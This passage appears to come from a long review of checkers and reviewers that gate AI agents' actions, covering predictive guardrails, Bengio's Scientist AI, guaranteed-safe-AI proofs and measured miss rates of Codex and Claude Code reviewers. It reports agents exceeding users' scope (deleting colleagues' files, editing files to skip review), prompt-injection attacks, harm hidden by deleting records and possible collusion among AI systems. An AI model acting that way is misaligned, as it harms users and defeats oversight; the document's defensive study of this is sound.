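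SafePred was tested with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the executive. The two benchmarks were OS-Harm, which covers desktop tasks, and WASP, which covers websites with malicious instructions planted in them. SafePred was compared with HarmonyGuard, which gives corrective feedback but does not predict later consequences.

| Checker | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
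|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Task completion rose along with compliance, so SafePred must have done more than obstruct the agent. The planted instructions had been diverting the agent from its task, and the checker's guidance returned it to that task.

Delayed harm is the main argument for prediction, but the evidence on it is thinner. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent already followed the rules 93.2% of the time without a checker, and SafePred raised this to 100%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 44 tasks, so the improvement is about three tasks. Removing the long-term forecast brought compliance back down to 93.1%, which suggests that the forecast was responsible. Removing the explanations of risk instead left compliance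 at 100% but reduced task completion to 15.9%, below the 22.7% that the agent achieved without a checker.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, replace the language model's written forecast with a small neural network that keeps a compact summary of everything the agent has done so far. For each proposed action, the network predicts the next state and computes two kinds of evidence. One score estimates whether this action would itself cause harm. The other estimates whether the whole sequence is drifting towards harm, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and then creates a public link to it. DreamGuard smooths the drift score over time and combines it with the immediate score into an overall risk S. Its rule is then:

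- block if the immediate score reaches a strict threshold;
- otherwise hold the action if S reaches a second threshold;
- otherwise let it pass.

Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using safe sequences, to limit false alarms. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of slowly accumulating risk, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe sequences, an average of 3.6 actions ahead. It raised a false alarm on 3.7% of safe sequences. A check took about 25 milliseconds.

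DreamGuard was trained on other sequences from SafetyDrift. On three benchmarks outside its training data, it caught 74 to 77% of unsafe sequences and raised false alarms on 10 to 29% of safe ones. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the executive, it reached a safety rate of 72.92% and kept useful work at 90.38%. These results are respectable for a check that takes so little compute, but a miss rate of roughly a quarter is too high for a deputy that decides alone on 400,000 euro payments.

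Predicting the next state mainly helped DreamGuard avoid flagging safe sequences. When Lin and colleagues removed the prediction on one benchmark, the catch rate fell only from 77.2% to 76.1%, but false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4%.

SafePred did badly in the same comparison. On SafetyDrift it caught 37.0% of unsafe sequences, raised false alarms on 44.4% of safe ones and took 7.7 seconds per check. Differences in testing may partly explain the contrast with the results Chen and colleagues reported. Lin and colleagues scored SafePred on recorded sequences, where it could only raise an alarm. Chen and colleagues let it send guidance back to a live agent, so their live results measure the forecast and the guidance together. *SeerGuard* (2026), which is for agents that operate phones, instead screens the user's instruction and then predicts the consequences of each action.

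### Four executives in two environments

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the effect of prediction from the effect of the gate by running four models as executives under three settings: no prediction, prediction as optional advice, and prediction with a gate. The digital environment, HarnessAudit, tests agents on office-style workflows with limits on which tools and data they may use. The household environment, IS-Bench, tests them on simulated chores such as cleaning a fan. In most runs, the same model served as both executive and predictor.

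Each cell below gives the results with no prediction, with advice and with a gate, in that order. The digital scores run from 0 to 100.

| Executive | Digital: safety | Digital: completion | Household: completed and confirmed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
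| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

In the digital tasks, the gate improved safety for all four executives, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, while advice lowered it for two of them. In the household tasks, the gate helped only Gemini. GLM gained the most from the gate in the digital tasks but lost the most in the household tasks, so a company can't assume that a gate tested in one environment will also work in another.

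Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Zhao and colleagues report three baseline safety scores for Qwen without prediction, one for each predictor they paired with it: 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. A two-point difference can evidently arise when nothing relevant has changed. The gate raised Qwen's safety score by 8.3 points when Qwen checked itself, but by only 2.7 with Gemini as the predictor and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

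The average digital task took about 135,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) without prediction and 850,000 with the gate, a 6.31-fold increase. For household tasks, the increase was 3.15-fold. Much of the increase comes from feeding the history and the rules to the model again for every check and revision.

### How far ahead the forecasts hold

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models as predictors on recorded runs, without a gate or executive. The predictions extended up to six actions ahead in the digital tasks and three in the household ones.

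Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model caught harmful actions. If 5 of 100 actions are harmful, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but has a catch rate of zero. Several models had good accuracy but a weak catch rate. For several of them, the catch rate dropped sharply after the first action, while accuracy stayed fairly steady. They also became worse at naming the rule that the later action would break. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained specifically to simulate agent environments, declined comparatively little.

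The test is demanding because forecasting three actions ahead requires guessing both what the executive will do and whether it will break a rule. A wrong guess about the plan counts as a wrong forecast. But a deputy faces the same difficulty unless the executive has committed to a plan that the gate can enforce.

### Foresight or obstruction

A gate could improve safety scores even if its forecasts were useless, because an executive that takes fewer actions has fewer opportunities to break a rule. Zhao and colleagues tested how much the forecasts mattered by deliberately corrupting them.

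One condition replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. Qwen's safety rose from 85.1 with normal forecasts to 88.6, while its completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The gate still used the original judgement of risk, so this result does not make the forecast worthless, but it shows that Qwen's safety gain did not depend on understanding why an action was dangerous. Gemini's safety and completion both fell when its explanations were made useless.

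The most drastic condition inverted the forecast, so that the gate blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, the highest of its eight conditions, while its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Most proposed actions are harmless, so an inverted gate blocks nearly everything, and the few violations it lets through affect the safety score less than all the actions it blocks.

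Part of the safety gain from a predictive gate therefore comes from simply blocking actions, but how large a part is hard to say. With normal forecasts, Qwen's safety rose 8.3 points while its completion fell 1.2 points. GLM's safety rose 10.1 points, but its completion fell 8.4, so Qwen's gain looks more like the result of foresight. A fairer comparison would use a gate that blocks just as often but at random, and none of the eight conditions included one.

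Zhao and colleagues then replaced the forecasts with dry runs, so the gate judged each action by what it had done in a sandbox. Gemini's safety score was 82.4, up from 72.2 with forecasts. Qwen scored 84.7 and GLM 73.8, both slightly below their scores with forecasts. Violations still occurred with all three models.

The two tests contain different kinds of harm, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the large benefit that Wu and colleagues found for dry runs. In their tasks with hidden tools, one command did the damage, and a record of that command exposed it. HarnessAudit also penalises breaches of access and information rules, which can depend on what the agent did earlier and what it does next. If the gate judges each action separately, the thief can still get paid after two accurate dry runs, one of a change to the vendor register and one of a payment to the account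 listed there.

Correct forecasts can also be too narrow. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an executive working as a compliance analyst consulted the predictor before filing a report. The predictor found no personal data in the report and returned a risk of zero. The executive took this as clearance and filed the report. The benchmark recorded a breach of a rule about access to neighbouring cases.

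In another run, the gate approved an action it had first blocked. A household agent proposed to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor's output recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch, so the agent proposed to pour again. This time the predictor's output described the strip as still live but the hazard as manageable, with a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

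The danger was the same at both verdicts. A deputy can avoid this failure if the software records the condition attached to each block and keeps the block until there is evidence that the condition has been met. If the deputy blocks the 400,000 euro payment until the treasurer has reached the supplier, and nobody answers the phone, a second request for the same payment should be blocked too.

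## Checkers that bound the probability of harm

The gate in the kettle example relied on a risk estimate of 0.45, but nobody had shown what that number meant. A threshold of 0.7 would be reckless if nearly half of all actions with that score ended in an accident, and any threshold would be hard to justify if the score meant only mild concern. Some researchers therefore want a checker that can support its estimate with an argument, or that can prove an action stays within agreed limits.

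### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI as such a checker. It estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its designers want it to have no goals of its own, because a checker with goals might approve harmful actions that serve those goals.

As a guardrail for another AI system, Scientist AI would handle each proposed action in three steps:

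1. It works out the plausible interpretations of the safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them.
3. If that probability exceeds a threshold, it blocks the action.

Suppose the company's rule is "pay only verified accounts". A lenient reading accepts a name match from the bank as verification, while a strict one requires someone to phone the supplier. If the bank reports a match but nobody has phoned, the 400,000 euro payment satisfies only the lenient reading. Scientist AI would count the payment as a violation as long as the strict reading is plausible, so the executive gains nothing by choosing the lenient one.

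The predictor's estimate may also be uncertain, in which case Bengio and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold. If the company tolerates a 5% risk, an action with an estimated risk of 3% shouldn't pass if that estimate could be off by four percentage points.

Scientist AI would also treat the supplier's email differently than an executive that believes it would. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want the training data to keep "someone claimed X" separate from "X is true". The email then shows only that someone wrote that the bank details had changed. The predictor has to infer why the message was written, and one possible explanation is that a thief wrote it.

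### Two theories about one email

A checker that can't tell which explanation is right must still decide how cautious to be. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this problem to a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the checker averages the members' forecasts, the majority can outweigh a correct warning from a minority. Following the most alarmed member avoids this, but one member with an absurd theory could block everything.

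Their compromise weighs alarm by plausibility. For each theory τ, the checker multiplies the theory's probability given the data D by the probability of harm H that the theory predicts for the action x. It picks the theory τ̃ with the largest product, then uses that theory's harm estimate alone:

block if P(H | x, τ̃, D) > C

where C is the threshold. With invented numbers for the invoice and a threshold of 5%, the calculation looks like this:

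| | Honest change of bank | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the theory | 97% | 3% |
| Probability of losing the money, if the theory is true | 0.1% | 90% |
| Product | 0.097% | 2.7% |

The average risk is the sum of the two products, about 2.8%, so a checker that averages would approve the payment. The cautious checker picks the theft theory because its product is larger, so it estimates the risk at 90% and blocks the payment.

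Now suppose the treasurer phones the supplier, who confirms the change. The call might cut the probability of the theft theory to 0.01%, without changing what either theory predicts. The product for theft then falls to 0.009%, the honest theory has the larger product, and the estimate drops to 0.1%. The call has removed most of the uncertainty that made the checker cautious, so the payment goes through.

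Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that, given enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this estimate, but the proof doesn't give a figure for how much data is enough. It requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a nonzero initial probability, and the observations to be independent draws from a process that doesn't change. Fraud doesn't meet the last condition, because thieves drop methods that stop working.

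They have another rule for when conditions change. The checker ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it kept. In the table, the theft theory has 3% of the total probability. With α at 1%, the checker keeps that theory and blocks the payment, but with α at 5%, it drops it and approves the payment.

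This rule's guarantee holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is smaller than δ times the initial probability of the true theory. For example, if the true theory's initial probability was one in a million and the company wants 95% confidence, α has to be below one in 20 million. The checker will then keep some very improbable theories, and a few of them may predict disaster from almost any action.

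Bengio and colleagues (2024) saw this in a small experiment. They simulated a gambling machine with ten arms that exploded if a single reward was too high, and ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves. With a very low α, the guardrail rejected almost every move, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. With a high α, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the cautious rule sometimes did slightly better than averaging and sometimes slightly worse. The proof is sound, but this test gives a company no strong reason to prefer the cautious rule to the average.

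A limit on the risk of each move also lets small risks add up. If each move has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion within 25 moves is about 93%.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Its main result so far is a mathematical argument, published in July 2026, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden aims.

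The argument in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' paper starts by grouping all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. Before training, some share of each group is dangerous. Call the largest such share R, and let C be the most by which training can multiply the share within any group. Then:

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, for a chatbot to gradually damage the mental health of 100 users, the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice, so a company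 can use the inequality to see what it would need to know, but not to calculate the bound.

This argument fits the invoice example poorly, because a thief needs only one wrong approval and the paper excludes isolated honest mistakes. The paper also leaves attacks through malicious inputs, such as the thief's email, to future work. The argument is more relevant to a deputy that secretly favours one supplier across hundreds of payments.

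Much of the engineering remains to be done. The paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models, including one on whether they can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and in September it announced a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany.

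LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, nobody can say how many fraudulent payments a Scientist AI deputy would miss.

### Proofs relative to a model

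Other researchers want a proof where one is possible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may overlook a serious failure and the system may behave differently once it is in use. The paper compares this with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

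Their framework, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components:

| Component | What it must supply | For the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of every effect that matters for safety, which should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few | How payments work, who controls which account, how thieves and suppliers behave |
| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, ideally chosen by collective deliberation | At most one payment in 100,000 goes to a thief |
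| Verifier | A proof or a bound, open to audit, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model | A proof that the payment process stays within that limit |

Most of the difficulty is in the world model. A company could plausibly prove that its software never releases money to a new account without a recorded phone call, because that proof needs only a model of the software. To prove that money never reaches a thief, the company would also have to model the thief, the phone network and the person who answers the call.

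Dalrymple and colleagues accept weaker guarantees where a proof isn't feasible. One such guarantee is an estimate of the upper limit on the probability of harm, which becomes more accurate as the verifier uses more computing power. Scientist AI is meant to provide this kind of guarantee.

### Separating planning from deciding

If a plan comes with a proof, the company doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the plan, because a simple program can check each step of the proof, even if finding the plan took great ingenuity. An earlier design by David Dalrymple relies on this advantage. One part of the system learns a model of the world, and people state what they want. A planner then searches for a plan that provably satisfies those wishes according to the model, and a separate part carries it out. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency adopted the approach in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million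 programme that Dalrymple designed.

Eric Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) separates the work in a similar way but relies less on proof. AI systems compete to propose plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems, specialised agents carry out the pieces, and further systems monitor the results. These steps are almost exactly Fama and Jensen's initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. Because people do the ratifying, the approach suits a few large plans better than thousands of payments.

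The AI systems might cooperate against the people. Drexler argues that this is hard when there are many systems with different training and goals, they have few ways to communicate, and a single defector can expose the plot. An executive and a deputy that run on the same model and exchange messages all day meet few of those conditions. A company that wants the protection Drexler describes would need more variety than one deputy provides.

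### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers already use machines they don't fully trust by keeping a simpler one ready to take over, an approach called *run-time assurance*. A well-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better. A simple, thoroughly verified controller is the backup, and a switch selects between them. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controls have a backup based on the proven control laws of the older 747.

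Before each step, the switch checks whether the complex controller's next action could take the system outside the *recoverable region*, the set of situations from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. If so, the simple controller takes over.

The switch has to predict only as far as its next check. After that, safety depends on the simple controller, whose behaviour engineers have already analysed. This avoids long forecasts, which became less reliable in Zhao and colleagues' tests the further ahead they extended.

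The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, used on the F-16 fighter since 2014, applies the idea to a human pilot. The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and hands back control. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out during a hard turn over Arizona.

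The system has saved more than ten pilots, although that count leaves out any crashes it failed to prevent. Its designers ranked avoiding the ground third among its priorities, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, so it waits until the last moment to act. Pilots would have good reason to switch off a system that kept interrupting them, just as users of coding agents switch off permission checks.

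Flight suits this design unusually well. A few variables, such as position, speed and attitude, describe most of what matters. The physics is known, and the terrain is mapped and doesn't move. Most importantly, pulling up is safe in nearly every situation where the system would use it.

### From an aircraft to a company

The invoice has some of these features. It has few variables, and the fallback is to hold the payment, which for a few days does little harm beyond annoying the supplier. But the company can't measure who controls a bank account the way an aircraft can measure its height, so it has to base the boundary on something it can observe. A fixed-rule program could hold every payment to a new account until the software has a record of a phone call. A deputy would still have to look for frauds the rule doesn't cover, such as an invoice for goods that never arrived.

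The analogy with flight is much weaker if the executive proposes to move all of the company's cash out of a bank rumoured to be failing.

Nobody has an adequate model of what would happen, because the result depends on what other depositors believe, whether the government steps in and how the company's lenders react. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the world model include too many outcomes rather than too few. Bengio and colleagues (2024) suggest that a checker might manage with partial theories, much as people cautiously imagine what could go wrong before a risky decision. Both replies help when at least one option looks safe in every plausible scenario. In the bank case, a broad enough model includes the bank's collapse, its recovery and a lender that calls in its loan if the cash moves, so a checker using it could reject both moving the cash and leaving it where it is.

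The company would also have to define harm. Losing its deposits would count, but it would have to decide whether speeding up a run that ruins other depositors does too. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave that choice to people. They concede that a definition able to withstand a determined search for loopholes would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but argue that the definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only what the guardrail blocks and isn't a goal the predictor is trained to pursue. That reasoning applies to the predictor, but the executive may still search for plans that the definition doesn't cover.

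A related loophole is hiding harm instead of avoiding it. If the deputy learns about fraud from suppliers' complaints, an executive could delete the complaints. Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the record. With a small α, their rule keeps both theories, so the checker can block the first tampering attempt if the "harm occurred" theory treats tampering as harmful.

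The hardest objection is that doing nothing may also be dangerous. Suppose moving the cash carries a 6% risk that the company can't pay wages next month, and leaving it carries a 20% risk. A checker with a fixed 5% limit would block the move and leave the company with the larger risk.

The guardrail in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' paper compares the two options instead. The paper defines it for releasing an answer, but applied to an action it would be:

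block if L(harm if the action runs) − L(harm if it is withheld) ≥ α

Here L is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, and α is now a limit on the increase in risk. For the bank, the difference is about −1.4, so the move passes. For the invoice, the risk is 2.8% from paying and 0.1% from waiting, so the difference is about 3.4, and a limit of 1 would block the payment.

The comparison removes the most obvious mistake, but it doesn't provide a safe option when every option is bad. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative choice, and say that other cases need a separate analysis and a conservative default policy. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest handing over to a simpler AI system with narrower powers, or to a person. A simpler system would have no more information about the bank, and the treasurer might need a day, which is longer than the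 company can wait.

Aviation engineers work out escape manoeuvres long before pilots need them. A company can sometimes prepare in advance too, but only for dangers it has foreseen. For instance, it can spread its cash across several banks so that it can safely wait a day.

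## How an AI reviewer reaches its verdict, and how often it is right

The most widely used AI reviewers come with no proof of safety and no bound on the probability of harm. When a coding agent proposes a risky action, a language model compares the action with what the user asked for and decides whether to allow it. OpenAI released its reviewer, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 and made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August. Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the default on every plan.

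### Why a second model decides

OpenAI's reason for using a separate reviewer resembles Fama and Jensen's case for separating management from control. Training optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Using a separate model call for that decision also makes the approval policy easier to test and improve.

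A finance executive trained to settle invoices would be under the same pressure when a bank's "close match" holds up a payment. But Auto-review is itself a Codex agent, so it may still make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews, even though their roles are separate.

### What the reviewer sees

Auto-review receives a shortened transcript and the exact request. The transcript includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. OpenAI leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts with read-only checks, but it rarely does.

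Anthropic's reviewer gets the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic left out the explanations because a persuasive one could lead the reviewer to a bad verdict, and the tool results because an attacker's instructions usually enter through them. When Anthropic tried adding both, the reviewer became worse at judging cases where the agent had gone too far. Showing it only the actions gave the lowest miss rate, but the reviewer then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

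In the invoice case, a reviewer of this kind would receive the treasurer's instructions and the payment order but not the supplier's email. The thief's wording couldn't influence it, but the reviewer also couldn't detect that the new account number came from an email.

Anthropic has since restored some facts to the reviewer by having the software collect them. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the software checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer. A payment system could likewise pass on the result of the bank's name check, without relying on the executive to report it.

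Auto mode reaches its verdict in up to two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. Anthropic published these results in March:

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
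| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage looks only at actions the first stage flagged, so it can release those actions but can't catch any that the first stage missed. It removed about 95% of the false blocks but increased the number of misses. The 17% miss rate is about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

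### What counts as permission

OpenAI tells its reviewer to block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted places, searching for passwords, broadly weakening security and permanently destroying data. Anthropic's longer, more specific list includes merging code that no person has approved and switching off the agent's own safeguards.

For both reviewers, the verdict also depends on what the user authorised. OpenAI lets its reviewer approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. Anthropic requires the user to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a program) does not authorise a force-push unless the user also names the branch. The permission normally covers one action. By that standard, "pay the supplier" would authorise a payment to a new account only if the user also gave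 the new account number.

The reviewer doesn't always apply the standard. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but accepted a vague remark as consent. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

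Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", auto mode blocks matching actions until they lift the ban. But the software condenses long conversations, and the ban can be lost if this removes the message that stated it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

When an agent delegates work to a helper agent, its instructions appear where a user's request would normally be. A reviewer that saw only the helper's conversation might therefore treat the instructions as fully authorised. Auto mode checks them before the helper starts, when it can still compare them with the original request.

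### After a refusal

When Auto-review and auto mode block an action, both give a reason and an instruction not to work around the block. Auto-review gives a written rationale, but in most sessions auto mode now gives only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". That may be too little for an AI finance executive, which would need to be told that a phone call to the supplier could clear the payment.

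Auto mode hands approval requests over to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. It switches back on when the user approves a request. Auto-review interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

These limits work less well when nobody is there. In March, auto mode ended an unattended run that reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working and can make more proposals, though the blocked action still doesn't run. An executive that pays invoices overnight would need a firmer rule, such as holding every payment to that supplier until the treasurer arrives.

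If auto mode's reviewer fails to return a verdict, the software blocks the action.

### What the companies measured

OpenAI ran Auto-review on a sample of its own staff's requests from March 2026, all of which users had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. If the users were right, the remaining 0.9% is roughly the false-block rate. Some users were probably wrong, since Trębacz and colleagues also report that users approve commands they don't fully understand.

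Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure a catch rate, so OpenAI constructed some:

| Constructed cases | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user wanted | 90.3% |
| Hostile instructions lead the agent to run outside code, leak secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| The same, plus deleting or tampering with data | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

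Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses in the third row were cases the reviewer considered not serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed. In the MonitoringBench figure, a run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any of its actions. That is easier than stopping every harmful action, and a single early miss could lose 400,000 euros.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then retested the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened reviewer caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.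 Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

Another comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones.

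The comparison can't establish whether auto mode caused that difference, because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well agents resist hostile instructions in what they read. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Without a reviewer, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a reviewer, none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The test is more informative about Auto-review, which prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, because Claude resisted nearly every attack itself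 and left auto mode's reviewer almost nothing to catch. OpenAI has since released a new version.

### When the instruction is vague

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for auto mode. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, built AmPermBench, a stress test of 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". An answer key lists the items the agent may change, which sit beside similar items it must leave alone. Nobody in the test is malicious, but many requests are unclear about how far the agent may go.

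Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests and attempted 253 actions that would change something. A second Claude model compared each action with the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

| | Actions | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the reviewer | 160 | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Never reached the reviewer | 93 | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
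| All | 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

More than a third of the actions bypassed the reviewer because auto mode lets an agent edit files in its own project without review. Anthropic reasoned that programmers can inspect and reverse such edits later. In AmPermBench, though, some project files held the live lists of jobs and stored data, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited a list directly. A vendor register kept as an ordinary file in the executive's workspace would have the same weakness.

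Of the actions that reached it, the reviewer blocked 29.7% of the out-of-scope ones and 31.9% of the permitted ones, so a block was no evidence that an action was out of scope. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's figure comes from actions that went wrong in everyday work, whereas AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their test also used a single agent model and simulated systems.

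### Did the reviewer miss the rule, or did nobody state it?

Both products have changed since the spring. Auto mode's reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default instead of Sonnet 4.6, although most edits inside the working directory still skip review. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran AmPermBench in the autumn with Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They counted only actions that reached a reviewer, so their results are comparable to the 70.3% above, not the 81.0%.

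Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

Yang and colleagues found that for 132 of these 143 actions, the rule a reviewer needed to judge the action correctly appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership, and the reviewer let the agent delete a colleague's files.

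Whether that verdict was a mistake is debatable. Nobody had told the reviewer about the rule. But Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and by that standard the reviewer should have stopped the deletion. The same standard would also stop many permitted deletions, because a reviewer that doesn't know the rule can't tell permitted deletions from forbidden ones.

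The researchers next added the missing limits to each request and submitted the same recorded actions again:

| Reviewer | Miss rate: original request | Miss rate: limits stated | False-block rate: original request | False-block rate: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both misses and false blocks fell, which a stricter or looser threshold could not have achieved. However, Yang and colleagues wrote the limits from the answer key, so the limits were correct and had none of the gaps that a real company's rules will have.

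Claude Code's 67% differs from the 13 of 24 in the live test because the reviewer doesn't always give the same answer. On three passes over the same 24 actions with the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16. An executive that resubmits a blocked payment unchanged may therefore get a different verdict.

More information about the targets helped only when the limits were clear. When nine models took the same test, their average miss rate was 58% with the original requests and 62% when they also saw the results of earlier tool calls. With the limits stated, the rate was 9% without those results and 2% with them. The deputy in the invoice case likewise needs both the rule that someone must confirm a new account by phone and a record of whether anyone did.

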